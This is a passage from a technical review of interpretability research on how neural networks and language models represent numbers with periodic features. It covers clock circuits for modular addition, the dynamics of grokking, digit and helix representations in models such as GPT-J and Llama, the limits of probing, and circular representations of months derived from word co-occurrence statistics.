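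For example, the three evenly spaced neurons described earlier, at phases of 0, 120 and 240 degrees, leave only the false peaks at 2a and 2b. These peaks come from the terms u²w and v²w, which cancel if each neuron is paired with a copy whose weights for b and for the answer are reversed in sign. In the copy, both terms change sign because w is reversed and squaring removes the reversal of v. The product u·v·w, which gives the useful wave, stays the same because the two reversals cancel. The resulting six neurons solve the task at one frequency.

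In Tian's experiments, about 95% of the solutions that gradient descent found matched constructions with four or six neurons per frequency. At modulus 113, six neurons for each of the 56 frequencies add up to 336 neurons, while the lookup-table solution in the same framework needs 113² = 12,769. Tian proves that training with weight decay favours solutions with fewer neurons, which puts memorisation at a disadvantage.

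### A hard case: square waves

Not all trained weights are sinusoids. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained an MLP with 256 ReLU neurons on 30% of the pairs modulo 97. The input weights of most neurons were close to square waves, with one positive value, one negative value and intermediate values only where the sign changes. The output weights looked like cosines. The pattern was strongly periodic in 212 neurons, and removing the other 44 lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

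A square wave is not a single Fourier mode. It is the series

(4/π)(cos θ − ⅓cos 3θ + ⅕cos 5θ − …),

with 81% of its power at the main frequency. The 90% that Morwani and colleagues measured in ReLU networks lies about halfway between this and a pure sinusoid, so their networks may show a milder form of the same effect.

Much of the standard account still holds. All 212 neurons had the same main frequency in both sets of input weights and in the output weights, and their output phases were almost exactly the sum of their input phases. The square shape may even help. Swaroop built networks by hand with random phases and ReLU neurons. At width 64, they answered 44.5% of questions correctly with square input waves and 36.5% with cosines. At width 512, both kinds were almost perfect. The margin theorem assumes squaring neurons, so it doesn't conflict with these results, but it can't explain them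 either.

ReLU does not seem to explain the square wave. It strengthens odd multiples of the main frequency, which make up a square wave, but in the wrong proportions. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* calculates that a training step on a pure wave pushes the third multiple 1/9 as hard as the main frequency, while a square wave needs 1/3. Cosines also fitted the input weights of that paper's ReLU network almost perfectly, although it used the same optimizer, AdamW.

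Another possible cause of the square waves, which Swaroop does not discuss, is the way AdamW applies weight decay. Mohamadi and colleagues cite a result that AdamW, when it uses all the training data at each step, can only settle on solutions in which no weight exceeds 1/λ, where λ is the strength of weight decay. The other weights can rise to the level of the largest without breaking this cap, and a wave whose weights do so becomes square. But Swaroop's weight decay of 1 implies a cap of 1, and the weights levelled off at about 0.45, so the cap alone cannot be the reason. Swaroop leaves open whether the cause is ReLU, strong weight decay or both. Training the same network with squaring neurons, and with several strengths of weight decay, would help to separate their effects.

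### Why generalisation comes late

At the start of training, a network's weights change so little that it behaves like a kernel method, which predicts outputs for new inputs by comparing them with the training examples under a fixed measure of similarity. With one-hot inputs, that measure treats all numbers alike. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that such a method cannot generalise on modular addition unless it trains on at least a fixed fraction of all possible examples, however large the modulus. It can still fit the training examples perfectly, which matches the memorising stage of grokking.

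Mohamadi and colleagues found that the network's own measure of similarity barely changed until the network had fitted its training data, then changed a lot. They also proved that networks which fit the data with small weights generalise from far fewer examples. The share of pairs needed falls roughly as 1/p^{1/3}, so it halves when the modulus p is eight times as large.

Wang and colleagues noticed that when some training labels are random, the network's loss at first falls faster on those examples than on the correctly labeled ones. In the addition table, two examples that share an input never share an answer, because a fixed value of a gives a different answer for every b. Random labels sometimes do coincide, and examples that share both an input and a label reinforce each other. The regularities that are easiest for a network to learn early are therefore absent from correct addition.

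### Following a network through grokking

Accuracy on unseen pairs can stay near zero for thousands of steps, so it reveals little about what is happening inside the network. Nanda and colleagues used the five key frequencies of their finished transformer to analyze earlier stages of its training with two measures, restricted loss and excluded loss. Restricted loss is computed with only the key frequencies kept in the logits, and it falls once those frequencies are enough to solve the task. Excluded loss is computed on the training examples with the key frequencies removed. It stays low while the network relies on memorization and rises as the network comes to depend on the Fourier circuit.

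| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | begins to fall | rises | high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The network thus builds the circuit over thousands of epochs while its visible performance hardly changes. The sudden improvement comes during cleanup, when weight decay removes the memorised answers that had been interfering. Calculating these measures requires the key frequencies of the finished network, so researchers can use them to explain the timing of grokking afterwards but not to predict it.

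*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* also finds three stages, in a two-layer network trained on 75% of the pairs modulo 23. In the first, which lasts about 2,200 steps, the network memorises the training pairs. It first learns those that appear in the training set in both orders, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, and its accuracy on the other training pairs temporarily falls to zero. Accuracy on unseen pairs reaches about 70%, but only because the network treats both orders of a pair alike. By the end of this stage, each neuron has a leading frequency, along with considerable noise. In the second stage, which lasts until about step 10,000, the loss and weight decay both drive the changes. The leading frequencies grow, weight decay prunes the others, and the loss on unseen pairs drops sharply. In the third stage, weight decay alone slowly finishes the pruning.

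In the transformer, the sum of squared weights falls throughout circuit formation, but in the two-layer network the weights keep growing until about step 10,000, after most of the improvement has happened. Shrinking weights are therefore not a reliable sign that a network is starting to generalise.

Swaroop's experiments give strong evidence that Fourier structure exists before a network generalises. When the MLP first fitted 99% of its training examples, it answered fewer than 0.01% of unseen pairs correctly. Swaroop read off each neuron's strongest frequency and its phases, then replaced the input weights with perfect square waves and the output weights with cosines. This raised accuracy to 81%. In another run, 30% of the training labels were wrong, and the network never generalised, ending at 0.23% accuracy. The same replacement raised it to 95.5%.

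An untrained network would have unrelated phases, so training must have produced this structure. But the original networks did not successfully use it to compute their answers, because the rest of their weights overwhelmed it. An observer could read a working algorithm from the periodic pattern in these networks long before the networks could use it on unseen pairs.

In *Where Grokking Happens*, Yang (2026) asked which parts of a transformer change their role during grokking. One proposal was that the neurons memorise first and attention takes over later. Yang trained twelve two-layer transformers on addition modulo 47 and compared the last checkpoint at which each was still memorising with the first at which it reliably generalised. At both checkpoints, Yang replaced the outputs of the embedding, attention and neurons with their training averages, in every combination, and credited each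 part with its average effect across the combinations. Yang used twelve control networks, trained on too little data to generalise, to measure how much would have changed without generalisation.

All three parts became more useful on unseen pairs, by 0.99 bits per example for the embedding, 1.01 for attention and 0.85 for the neurons. Attention already contributed more than the neurons to the training answers when the networks first memorised them, and it remained ahead in later checkpoints, so the proposed handover between them did not occur. Attention was also already directed at the right tokens before the networks generalised.

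The main change was in attention's output. Products and other combinations of waves at a few frequencies accounted for 67% to 92% of the first attention layer's gain, depending on how Yang replaced the missing outputs. Removing these frequencies did more damage after the transition than before, by 2.8 bits for unseen pairs and 1.1 bits for training pairs. In another set of networks, these frequencies affected the output almost entirely through the second layer's neurons.

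Yang concludes that grokking recodes a circuit that is already spread across the network. This fits the gradual circuit formation that Nanda and colleagues described, but Yang's comparison starts from the last memorising checkpoint, when much of the Fourier circuit may already exist. The experiments show where usefulness changed, and Yang does not claim to show which part changed first.

### What weight decay does

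In the early equations, a wave grows in proportion to the square of its size, while weight decay shrinks it in proportion to the size itself. For a well-aligned wave this gives

dr/dt = r² − λr,

so the wave grows only if r is larger than λ. With λ = 0.9 in the units of the earlier table, frequency A grows from 1.0 and B shrinks from 0.8. Frequency C also dies out, because it is not aligned in time. Weight decay therefore acts as a threshold, and Wang and colleagues observed the result in training: most neurons shrank towards zero while a few grew, and those that grew were strongly periodic.

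They also trained networks with different amounts of weight decay on 80% of the pairs modulo 113, after replacing a tenth of the labels with random ones.

| Weight decay | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fits all training labels, including the random ones; 0% correct on unseen pairs |
| 0.0001 | Fits nearly all training labels; almost 100% correct on unseen pairs |
| 0.0005 | Generalises and ignores the random labels |
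| 0.001 | Fails to learn |

These values apply to the optimizer Adam. AdamW applies weight decay differently and needed roughly 1,000 times as much for a similar effect, so the numbers in different papers are not directly comparable.

The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, and they took much longer with less regularisation. Weight decay is not always necessary, since the network in the best-known run by Power and colleagues eventually generalised without it. Mohamadi and colleagues could also remove the delay before generalisation entirely by changing the scale of the initial weights.

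## Periodic number representations in language models

Language models represent numbers partly with waves, mainly of periods 2, 5 and 10. Ordinary addition does not wrap around, so it has no obvious need for waves, but these periods fit decimal notation, in which the last digit repeats every ten numbers. Interventions provide fairly good evidence that models use these waves to add. Finding the waves in a model is not enough to show this, because they also appear in models that can't make use of them.

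### Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and a separate token for every number up to 520. The Fourier transform of its number embeddings had spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The three shorter periods are harmonics of period 10, so the sum of these waves depends only on a number's last digit. Other pretrained models had similar spikes.

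They then fine-tuned the model on sums of two numbers up to 260, and it answered 99.74% of unseen questions correctly. To see what each layer contributed, they converted its output directly into logits for all the numbers. For 15 + 93, most neuron layers gave higher logits to numbers near the answer, 108, and one did so for all even numbers. Nearly all the attention layers gave higher logits to numbers with the same remainder as 108 when divided by some small number. A slow wave can pick out the region around 108, but its peak is too broad to separate 108 from 107, so the fast waves make that distinction.

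To test this causally, they removed either the slow waves (periods longer than about 10) or the fast ones from the layers' outputs:

| Removed from | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Neuron layers | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors fit this explanation. When the filter removed slow waves from the neuron layers, answers were typically wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. When it removed fast waves from the attention layers, answers were wrong by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that neuron layers mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention layers mainly work out remainders. However, their filter removes only waves that are visible when a layer's output is converted directly into logits, so it could miss fast waves that a neuron layer passes to later layers in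 another form.

The periodic components appear to come from pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from random weights, it developed no Fourier spikes and reached only 94.44% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, reached 53.95% from random weights, but 100% in all five runs when it started with pretrained embeddings, which they kept fixed. Pretrained embeddings therefore help a great deal, but this doesn't show that the periodic components are the reason, since the embeddings also contain other information, such as the rough size of each number.

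### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a formula for the whole representation, in which the hidden state for a number a is a weighted combination of a itself and a cosine and sine of a at each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. With one period, this curve would be a helix, which goes round a circle while advancing along a line, and with four periods it goes round four circles as it advances. They studied three models, without fine-tuning, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

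They tested the formula by activation patching, which means copying an activation into another run of the model. They ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, replaced that number's hidden state in one layer with the formula's prediction for a, and measured how much the logit of the answer for a rose. For comparison, they inserted the real hidden state, a version cut down to its nine main directions of variation, and a fitted polynomial with as many terms as the helix. The table gives the largest rise at any layer, as a percentage of the largest rise that the real state produced. (For the remainder modulo 2, the real state raised the logit by only about 1, compared with 5 to 8 on the other tasks, so the differences in that row are small.)

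| Task | Helix | Circles without the line | Nine main directions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| 1.5 × a | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| Remainder of a modulo 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition and subtraction, the helix recovered most of the effect of the real hidden state, almost entirely through its circles. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data. On three of the other tasks, the helix did worse than the nine main directions, which suggests that the hidden states contain structure the formula leaves out.

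Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced how GPT-J adds. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits. About 1% of the model's neurons are enough to answer 80% of the questions. When the researchers replaced the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves in a, b and a + b, the model kept about three quarters of that performance.

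They call this the clock algorithm, after the one in small networks, but they could not isolate the step in which the model multiplies waves in a by waves in b. That step distinguishes the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm. They have good evidence that GPT-J starts with waves in a and b and ends with waves in a + b, but how it gets from one to the other is still an open question.

### The neurons that add in Llama

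Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, located much of the addition in Llama 3.1 8B in a single layer. They first trained a search procedure to find the directions that carry the sum, by checking whether swapping activations along those directions changed the answer as expected. Only 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer, write strongly to these directions. Each neuron's activity repeats with the sum at a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and each writes to a wave of the same period. Removing the 28 neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. When the researchers removed all the other neurons in the layer instead, accuracy was still 86%. (The model uses mostly the same neurons for questions about months.)

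For each period, the neurons' outputs add up to an arrow that points to the sum's position on that circle. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, uses the number 17 to show why several circles help, much as several key frequencies do in modular addition. On the circle of period 100, 17 is only 3.6 degrees from 16 and 18, but on the circle of period 2 it is directly opposite both. When Feucht and colleagues removed only the two period-2 neurons, the model shifted probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

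Researchers could also change the model's answer by setting the waves to represent a different sum, but they did this with waves scaled to ten times their natural size. Other activity in the model apparently also carries the answer, so the waves are an important part of the mechanism but perhaps not all of it.

### Digits or waves

Levy and Geva (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* by examining errors. When Llama 3 8B adds seven numbers, most of its errors are multiples of 10 or 100. When it adds between four and eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affect a single digit, which often isn't the last one. A model that represented each sum only as a position on a line would more often be off by 1 or 2. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in prompted models, where 93% of GPT-J's errors and all of GPT-4's were multiples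 of 10. They interpreted this as evidence of Fourier features, but a model that worked digit by digit would make the same errors.

Levy and Geva trained one probe for each digit position to map a hidden state to a point on a circle, with the ten possible digits spaced 36 degrees apart. On numbers held out from training, the probes recovered all the digits 91% of the time for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B. Probes for the digits in most other bases rarely exceeded 20%. A probe that used a single circle for the whole number was right less than 1% of the time.

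They also intervened on Llama, using prompts that ask for a number plus 0. They reflected one digit's point to the opposite side of its circle, which should change that digit by 5, so that 375 becomes 325. The model gave exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, compared with 0.1% for a random replacement. In 47% to 50% of cases, the answer was close to the intended one. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may also have other representations of the number. The low rate of exact answers would also make sense if the model uses several waves. Changing the last digit by 5 changes the number's parity, but the intervention targets only the circle of period 10, so a separate wave of period 2 might still carry the old parity.

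Digit circles and a helix are hard to tell apart with these methods. For the last digit, both are a wave of period 10. For the tens digit, a probe could read every digit correctly even if the model had only a smooth wave of period 100. From 70 to 79, the angle of that wave goes from 252 to 284.4 degrees, staying within 16.2 degrees of the middle of the range. The middles of neighbouring ranges are 36 degrees apart, so a probe that rounds to the nearest middle always gets the tens digit right. Rotating the wave by half a turn also adds 50, the same effect as changing the tens digit by 5. A better test would compare numbers such as 70 and 79, which should share a point if the model represents digits but be about 32 degrees apart if it represents a smooth wave.

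Researchers disagree in a similar way about the part of the representation that tracks size. Some find that numbers lie on a straight line, and others find that they lie on a logarithmic scale, where large numbers are closer together. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) argues that both can be right, because a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches, so a linear probe can succeed on it.

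### Whose shape is it?

When a probe finds a helix for one quantity, the helix may represent a different quantity. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, 3 × 7 = 21 determines the last digit, so a probe could also read that digit from a representation of 21. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested for this with two-digit addition and multiplication in the three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied. They examined many quantities, such as digits, carries and sums, at five layers each. For each quantity, they asked whether it could be decoded, what shape it formed, whether the shape represented that quantity or another, and whether removing the shape's directions changed the output.

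The quantity could be decoded from unprocessed activations in 89% of cases. The best-fitting shape was usually a ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes with the number, or a torus, which combines two circles. A plain helix was best in only 2 of 1,457 cases. That helix had one period, while Kantamneni and Tegmark's had four, so this result is not evidence against theirs.

To find out which quantity a shape belonged to, Kumar and colleagues removed the directions of related quantities and fitted the shapes again. They counted a shape as the quantity's own only if the evidence for it then increased. By this rule, 81% of the shapes were inherited from related quantities, and only 46 of 1,330 cases passed all four tests. The rule is strict, and for some quantities, such as the last digit in the example, it labels shapes inherited almost by definition. Inherited shapes affected the output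 in 42% of cases, compared with 41% for the others, so the low total doesn't mean that models rarely use these shapes. However, it makes a successful probe for one quantity weak evidence that the model represents that quantity separately.

### The same spike with separate and overlapping classes

The models above have both spikes and usable structure. Fu and colleagues proved that the first does not imply the second. Take N numbers with embeddings e(n) and a period q that divides N. Sort the numbers into q classes by their remainder r after division by q. Let μ_r be the average embedding in class r and μ the average over all numbers. Then

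(1/q) Σ ‖μ_r − μ‖² = Φ/N²,

where Φ is the power at period q and its harmonics, that is, at the frequencies N/q, 2N/q, …, (q − 1)N/q, added up over all coordinates. The power therefore measures exactly how far apart the class averages are. It contains no information about how widely the members of each class scatter around their average.

The theorem shows that if Φ is zero, all the class averages coincide and a linear probe does no better than guessing. It also shows that, however large Φ is, there are embeddings with that much power on which even the best linear classifier does arbitrarily little better than guessing.

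The first part holds for probes fitted by logistic regression, as theirs were, but not for every linear boundary. For example, if four even numbers have the embeddings −3, 1, 1, 1 and four odd numbers have 3, −1, −1, −1, both groups average 0, yet a boundary at 0 classifies six of the eight numbers correctly.

For the second part, Fu and colleagues construct an embedding that is a single number. Every n can be written as r + qm, where m counts how many full periods lie below it. They set

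e(n) = Ar + Bm.

With period 2, r is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones. The table shows the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 7 with A = 4 and two choices of B.

| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| B = 5 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 |

The power at period 2 is the square of the difference between the sum of the even numbers' embeddings and the sum of the odd numbers' embeddings. This is (6 − 22)² = 256 with B = 1 and (30 − 46)² = 256 with B = 5. Both are spikes, since the power at the neighbouring frequency is about 5 with B = 1 and about 117 with B = 5.

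With B = 1, the even numbers lie between 0 and 3 and the odd ones between 4 and 7, so a boundary at 3.5 separates them. With B = 5, even and odd numbers alternate along the line. A linear classifier can place only one boundary there, so it can classify at most five of the eight numbers correctly. In general, the maximum accuracy for this construction with N numbers and period q is 1/q + (q − 1)/N. With 1,000 numbers and period 2, that is 50.1%, barely above chance.

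Even the complete spectrum doesn't determine whether an embedding separates even from odd numbers. Suppose the overlapping embedding in the table had two coordinates, 4r and 5m, instead of their sum. Its total power at every frequency above 0 would stay the same, because r and m never contribute to the same frequency, but the first coordinate alone would separate even from odd perfectly. Separation depends on whether the periodic signal and the scatter share a direction, and adding up the power over all coordinates discards the directions of the waves.

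Fu and colleagues measure this with the ratio of between-class to within-class variance, taken along the direction that maximizes it. The power at period q determines this ratio only to within a factor of (q − 1)κ, where the condition number κ is the largest within-class variance in any direction divided by the smallest.

### Three networks with the same training text

The theorem shows that spikes can occur without separable classes. The LSTM described at the start is an example, since it has large spikes but its remainders can't be read out. Besides the LSTM and the transformer, Fu and colleagues trained a Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network that updates its memory by a mostly linear rule. All three models had roughly 300 million parameters and were trained on the same 10 billion or so tokens of educational web pages.

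The probe scores for these networks are values of Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for guessing:

κ = 100 · (accuracy − 1/q)/(1 − 1/q).

Guessing modulo 10 is right 10% of the time, so the transformer's kappa of 85 corresponds to an accuracy of 86.5%, and the Gated DeltaNet's kappa of 78 to about 80%. The LSTM stayed at chance. Its condition number was 8,569, so its power at period 10 determines the best ratio only to within a factor of about 77,000.

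Reducing the LSTM from twelve layers to four made no difference. Adding residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, lowered the condition number to 1,048 and raised kappa to 85 for modulo 2 and 39 for modulo 10. This fairly small design change made much of the structure readable, so recurrence itself isn't the obstacle.

The optimizer also affected kappa, though less. Switching from AdamW to Muon, a newer method for updating weight matrices, raised kappa modulo 10 from 72 to 85 for the transformer and from 70 to 78 for the Gated DeltaNet, but lowered it from 80 to 77 for Mamba-2, another recurrent network. The spectra were nearly the same with either optimizer.

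### What the training text contributes

Fu and colleagues also kept the transformer fixed and altered its training data in ways that each removed one kind of information. All the versions produced nearly identical spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, but the probes gave very different results:

| Training data | Kappa modulo 10 |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85 |
| At most 8 numbers visible to one another | 77 |
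| At most 2 | 53 |
| Only 1 | 45 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 52 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 41 |
| Sequences of numbers swapped between documents | 29 |
| Every number replaced at random | chance |

The last and most informative version replaced each number with a random draw that followed the overall frequencies of numbers in the text. Round numbers stayed as common as before, but the words and numbers around a number no longer provided any information about it. The spikes remained, but the remainders could no longer be decoded. Number frequencies are therefore enough to produce spikes, while decodable remainders depend on the contexts in which numbers occur.

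No single kind of context accounts for all of it. A model that never sees two numbers together still reaches a kappa of 45, so the surrounding words help. Swapping number sequences between documents keeps the order of the numbers but breaks their connection to the surrounding words, and the model then reaches 29.

The readable structure also seems to be useful. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned both the original transformer and the one trained on random numbers to add six- and nine-digit numbers. The original learned much faster, although both started with the same kind of spikes. But random replacement also removes information about the size of numbers, so readable remainders may not be the only reason for the difference.

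During ordinary text training, the spikes and the probes' accuracy grew smoothly together, without the sudden change seen in grokking. Remainders can also be read from large pretrained models. In eight models with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters, kappa was at least 98 for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. For remainders modulo 7, kappa was close to chance in seven of the models and reached 84 only in the largest, DeepSeek-V3.

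### How the tokenizer creates a modular task

A model can also learn the structure from arithmetic alone, depending on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random weights on addition, with numbers cut into groups of three digits. In 123,456 + 200,600 = 324,056, the last token of the answer is 056, which is 456 + 600 modulo 1,000. Every token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, sometimes with a carried 1, so the model has to learn modular addition even though the full sum doesn't wrap around. With operands of up to nine digits, training with either optimizer produced sharp spikes and almost perfect probes modulo 2, 5 and 10.

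When all the numbers and answers were below 1,000, each was a single token and no sum wrapped around. The spectra differed between optimizers and random starting points, and the probes stayed near chance. One AdamW run learned to add unseen pairs, while the other never did. This agrees with the result from Zhou and colleagues' GPT-2-XL, which was trained from random weights with single-token numbers and developed no spikes. In a more direct comparison on six-digit addition, a tokenizer with three-digit tokens led to the usual spikes and to remainders that probes could read, but one with six-digit tokens led to neither.

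The number base determines the periods. After training on six-digit addition in base 15, probes could read remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies, and the probes did no better than chance. Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem, since 10 and 15 are products of two different primes, while 16 = 2⁴ can't be split into coprime factors greater than 1. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a remainder modulo 16 still determines whether a number is even, and the network could have used that.

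### Agreement between models

If training text and number tokens shape the waves, different models should end up with similar ones. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared number embeddings in eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. They calculated the similarity between every pair of number embeddings within each model, then compared these patterns between models. For every pair of models, the patterns agreed more closely for numbers than for a random sample of other tokens, although some Phi models matched the others less well.

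They also ranked the Fourier frequencies in each model by strength and found that the top 63 were the same in all eight. This match is less striking than it sounds, because they chose 63 as the largest cutoff at which the agreement was perfect. Fu and colleagues' results weaken this evidence further, since models can share spikes merely because the same numbers are common in their training text. The comparison of similarity patterns is better evidence, because it depends on how individual numbers are arranged.

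Štefánik and colleagues then tested whether the waves persist beyond the embeddings. Their probe classifies the numbers 0 to 999, and each of its features must follow a single sine wave with a trainable frequency, phase and amplitude. In most layers of six models, these probes identified more than 90% of held-out numbers in ordinary sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking. For Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on one layer usually worked on the others, except the first and last. Probes trained on sentences also worked on arithmetic prompts, but those trained on arithmetic prompts did poorly on sentences.

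Finally, when a model had answered a question wrongly, they moved its activations towards the pattern the probe associated with the right answer. At the best layer and strength, this corrected up to 30% of errors in multiplication and 42% in division. The directions the probe finds can therefore influence the output. But the researchers had to supply the right answer, so the experiment doesn't show that imprecise waves had caused the errors.

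### What a spectrum alone establishes

A spike at period 10 in a model's number embeddings shows that the average embedding differs between last digits. The frequencies of numbers in the text can produce this spike alone, so the natural baseline is a model trained on text with its numbers randomly replaced. A table of random values is too weak a baseline. If the spike is missing, a linear probe fitted to the embeddings will fail, but later layers can still compute features that the embeddings lack. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark's fits became much more effective after the first layer.

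Spikes in a spectrum and successful probes do not show that a model uses the waves. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found readable waves of period 10 near the end of every model it examined. In two of the models, gemma-4-26b and muse-glimmer-30b, the last digit was easiest to read at a layer where no intervention on it changed the answer. Apart from one set of digit directions in gemma-4-26b, the periodic and digit features accompanied the answer but had no detectable effect on it. The evidence that models use their waves for addition therefore comes from the filtering, patching and neuron removals, and the spectra add little to it.

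## Circles for months, musical chords and stars, and whether models compute with them

Language models also represent some words that are not numbers with waves. Months and weekdays lie on circles in calendar order, chords lie on the circle of fifths, and star names lie on a sphere that resembles the night sky. How often words occur together in text explains much of this geometry, whether or not a model calculates with it. The most detailed study of calendar questions found that the model answers them by ordinary base-10 addition.

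### Weekdays and months on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for such shapes automatically. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A circle spans two dimensions, so the dictionary tends to cover it with many similar directions. The researchers grouped similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and examined the shape of the results. They found circles for weekdays and months in both GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and for years of the 20th century in GPT-2 small.

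They also define when a pattern really needs two dimensions. It doesn't if some rotation splits it into two statistically independent parts, as might be possible for latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, as might be possible for breeds of dog. A circle can't be split in either way. Its two coordinates are not independent, because knowing the cosine of an angle leaves at most two possible values for the sine. (This sense of "irreducible" is unrelated to the irreducible representations of a group.)

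Engels and colleagues also made two stronger claims, both of which later work has qualified. They claimed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes three days after Friday. They also claimed that the weekday circle represents time continuously, so that a point between Monday and Tuesday stands for a time between them.

### How word statistics produce a circle

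Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circles to the training text. They start from word embeddings, an older and simpler technique that learns only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. If P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j together, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities, the score of the pair is

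M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / ½(P_ij + P_iP_j).

The score is 0 for two words that occur together as often as chance would produce, and 1 if they occur together three times as often as that. Training adjusts the embeddings so that the dot product of two words' vectors is close to their score. The best fit uses the eigenvectors of M, the table of scores. An eigenvector is a pattern over the words that multiplication by M only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Each coordinate of the embeddings is one eigenvector times the square root of its eigenvalue's absolute value.

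Suppose the score of two months depends only on the time between them, so January and February have the same score as November and December. Then moving every month forward by one leaves the table of scores unchanged. As with the addition table, the patterns that fit this symmetry are Fourier modes, and these modes also appear in the embeddings.

Four seasons are enough to see this. Let each season have a score of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0.2 with the opposite season:

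| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The cosine of frequency 1 has the values 1, 0, −1, 0 over the seasons. Multiplying the winter row by it gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, the spring row gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the other two rows give −0.8 and 0. The result is 0.8 times the original pattern, so the cosine is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.8. The sine, 0, 1, 0, −1, has the same eigenvalue. The alternating pattern, 1, −1, 1, −1, has eigenvalue 0.2, and the constant pattern, which shifts all seasons equally, has eigenvalue 2.2.

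After scaling each pattern to length 1 and multiplying by the square root of its eigenvalue, we get these embeddings, without the constant:

| | Cosine | Sine | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Spring | 0 | 0.63 | −0.22 |
| Summer | −0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Autumn | 0 | −0.63 | −0.22 |

The first two coordinates place the seasons on a circle. The third moves them alternately up and down, which bends the circle into a saddle. Researchers had already seen this shape in the months. The up-and-down movement is the circle's second harmonic, which is weaker than the first because the scores change gradually around the year.

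In English Wikipedia, the scores for pairs of months fit the assumption well and fall off roughly exponentially with the time between the two months. Karkada and colleagues used this to predict the shape of the embeddings. The prediction closely matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of the language model Gemma 2 2B. It matched the relative strengths of the waves, but usually not their absolute size. The word "May" was out of place in the word embeddings because it is also a verb. In Gemma, the distortion faded when the prompt made clear that the word was a month.

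The proofs apply only to word embeddings. The same geometry has been observed in language models but not proved to arise there. It is plausible that it would, since these models learn how pairs of words occur together before they learn more complicated patterns.

### Circles without the months' own statistics

The circle does not depend on how often the months occur with one another. In their abstract, Karkada and colleagues describe removing all sentences in which two months appear together. In the experiment, they instead set the score for every pair of months to 0, as if months occurred together only by chance. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, still placed the months on a circle in the right order and closely reproduced the original scores.

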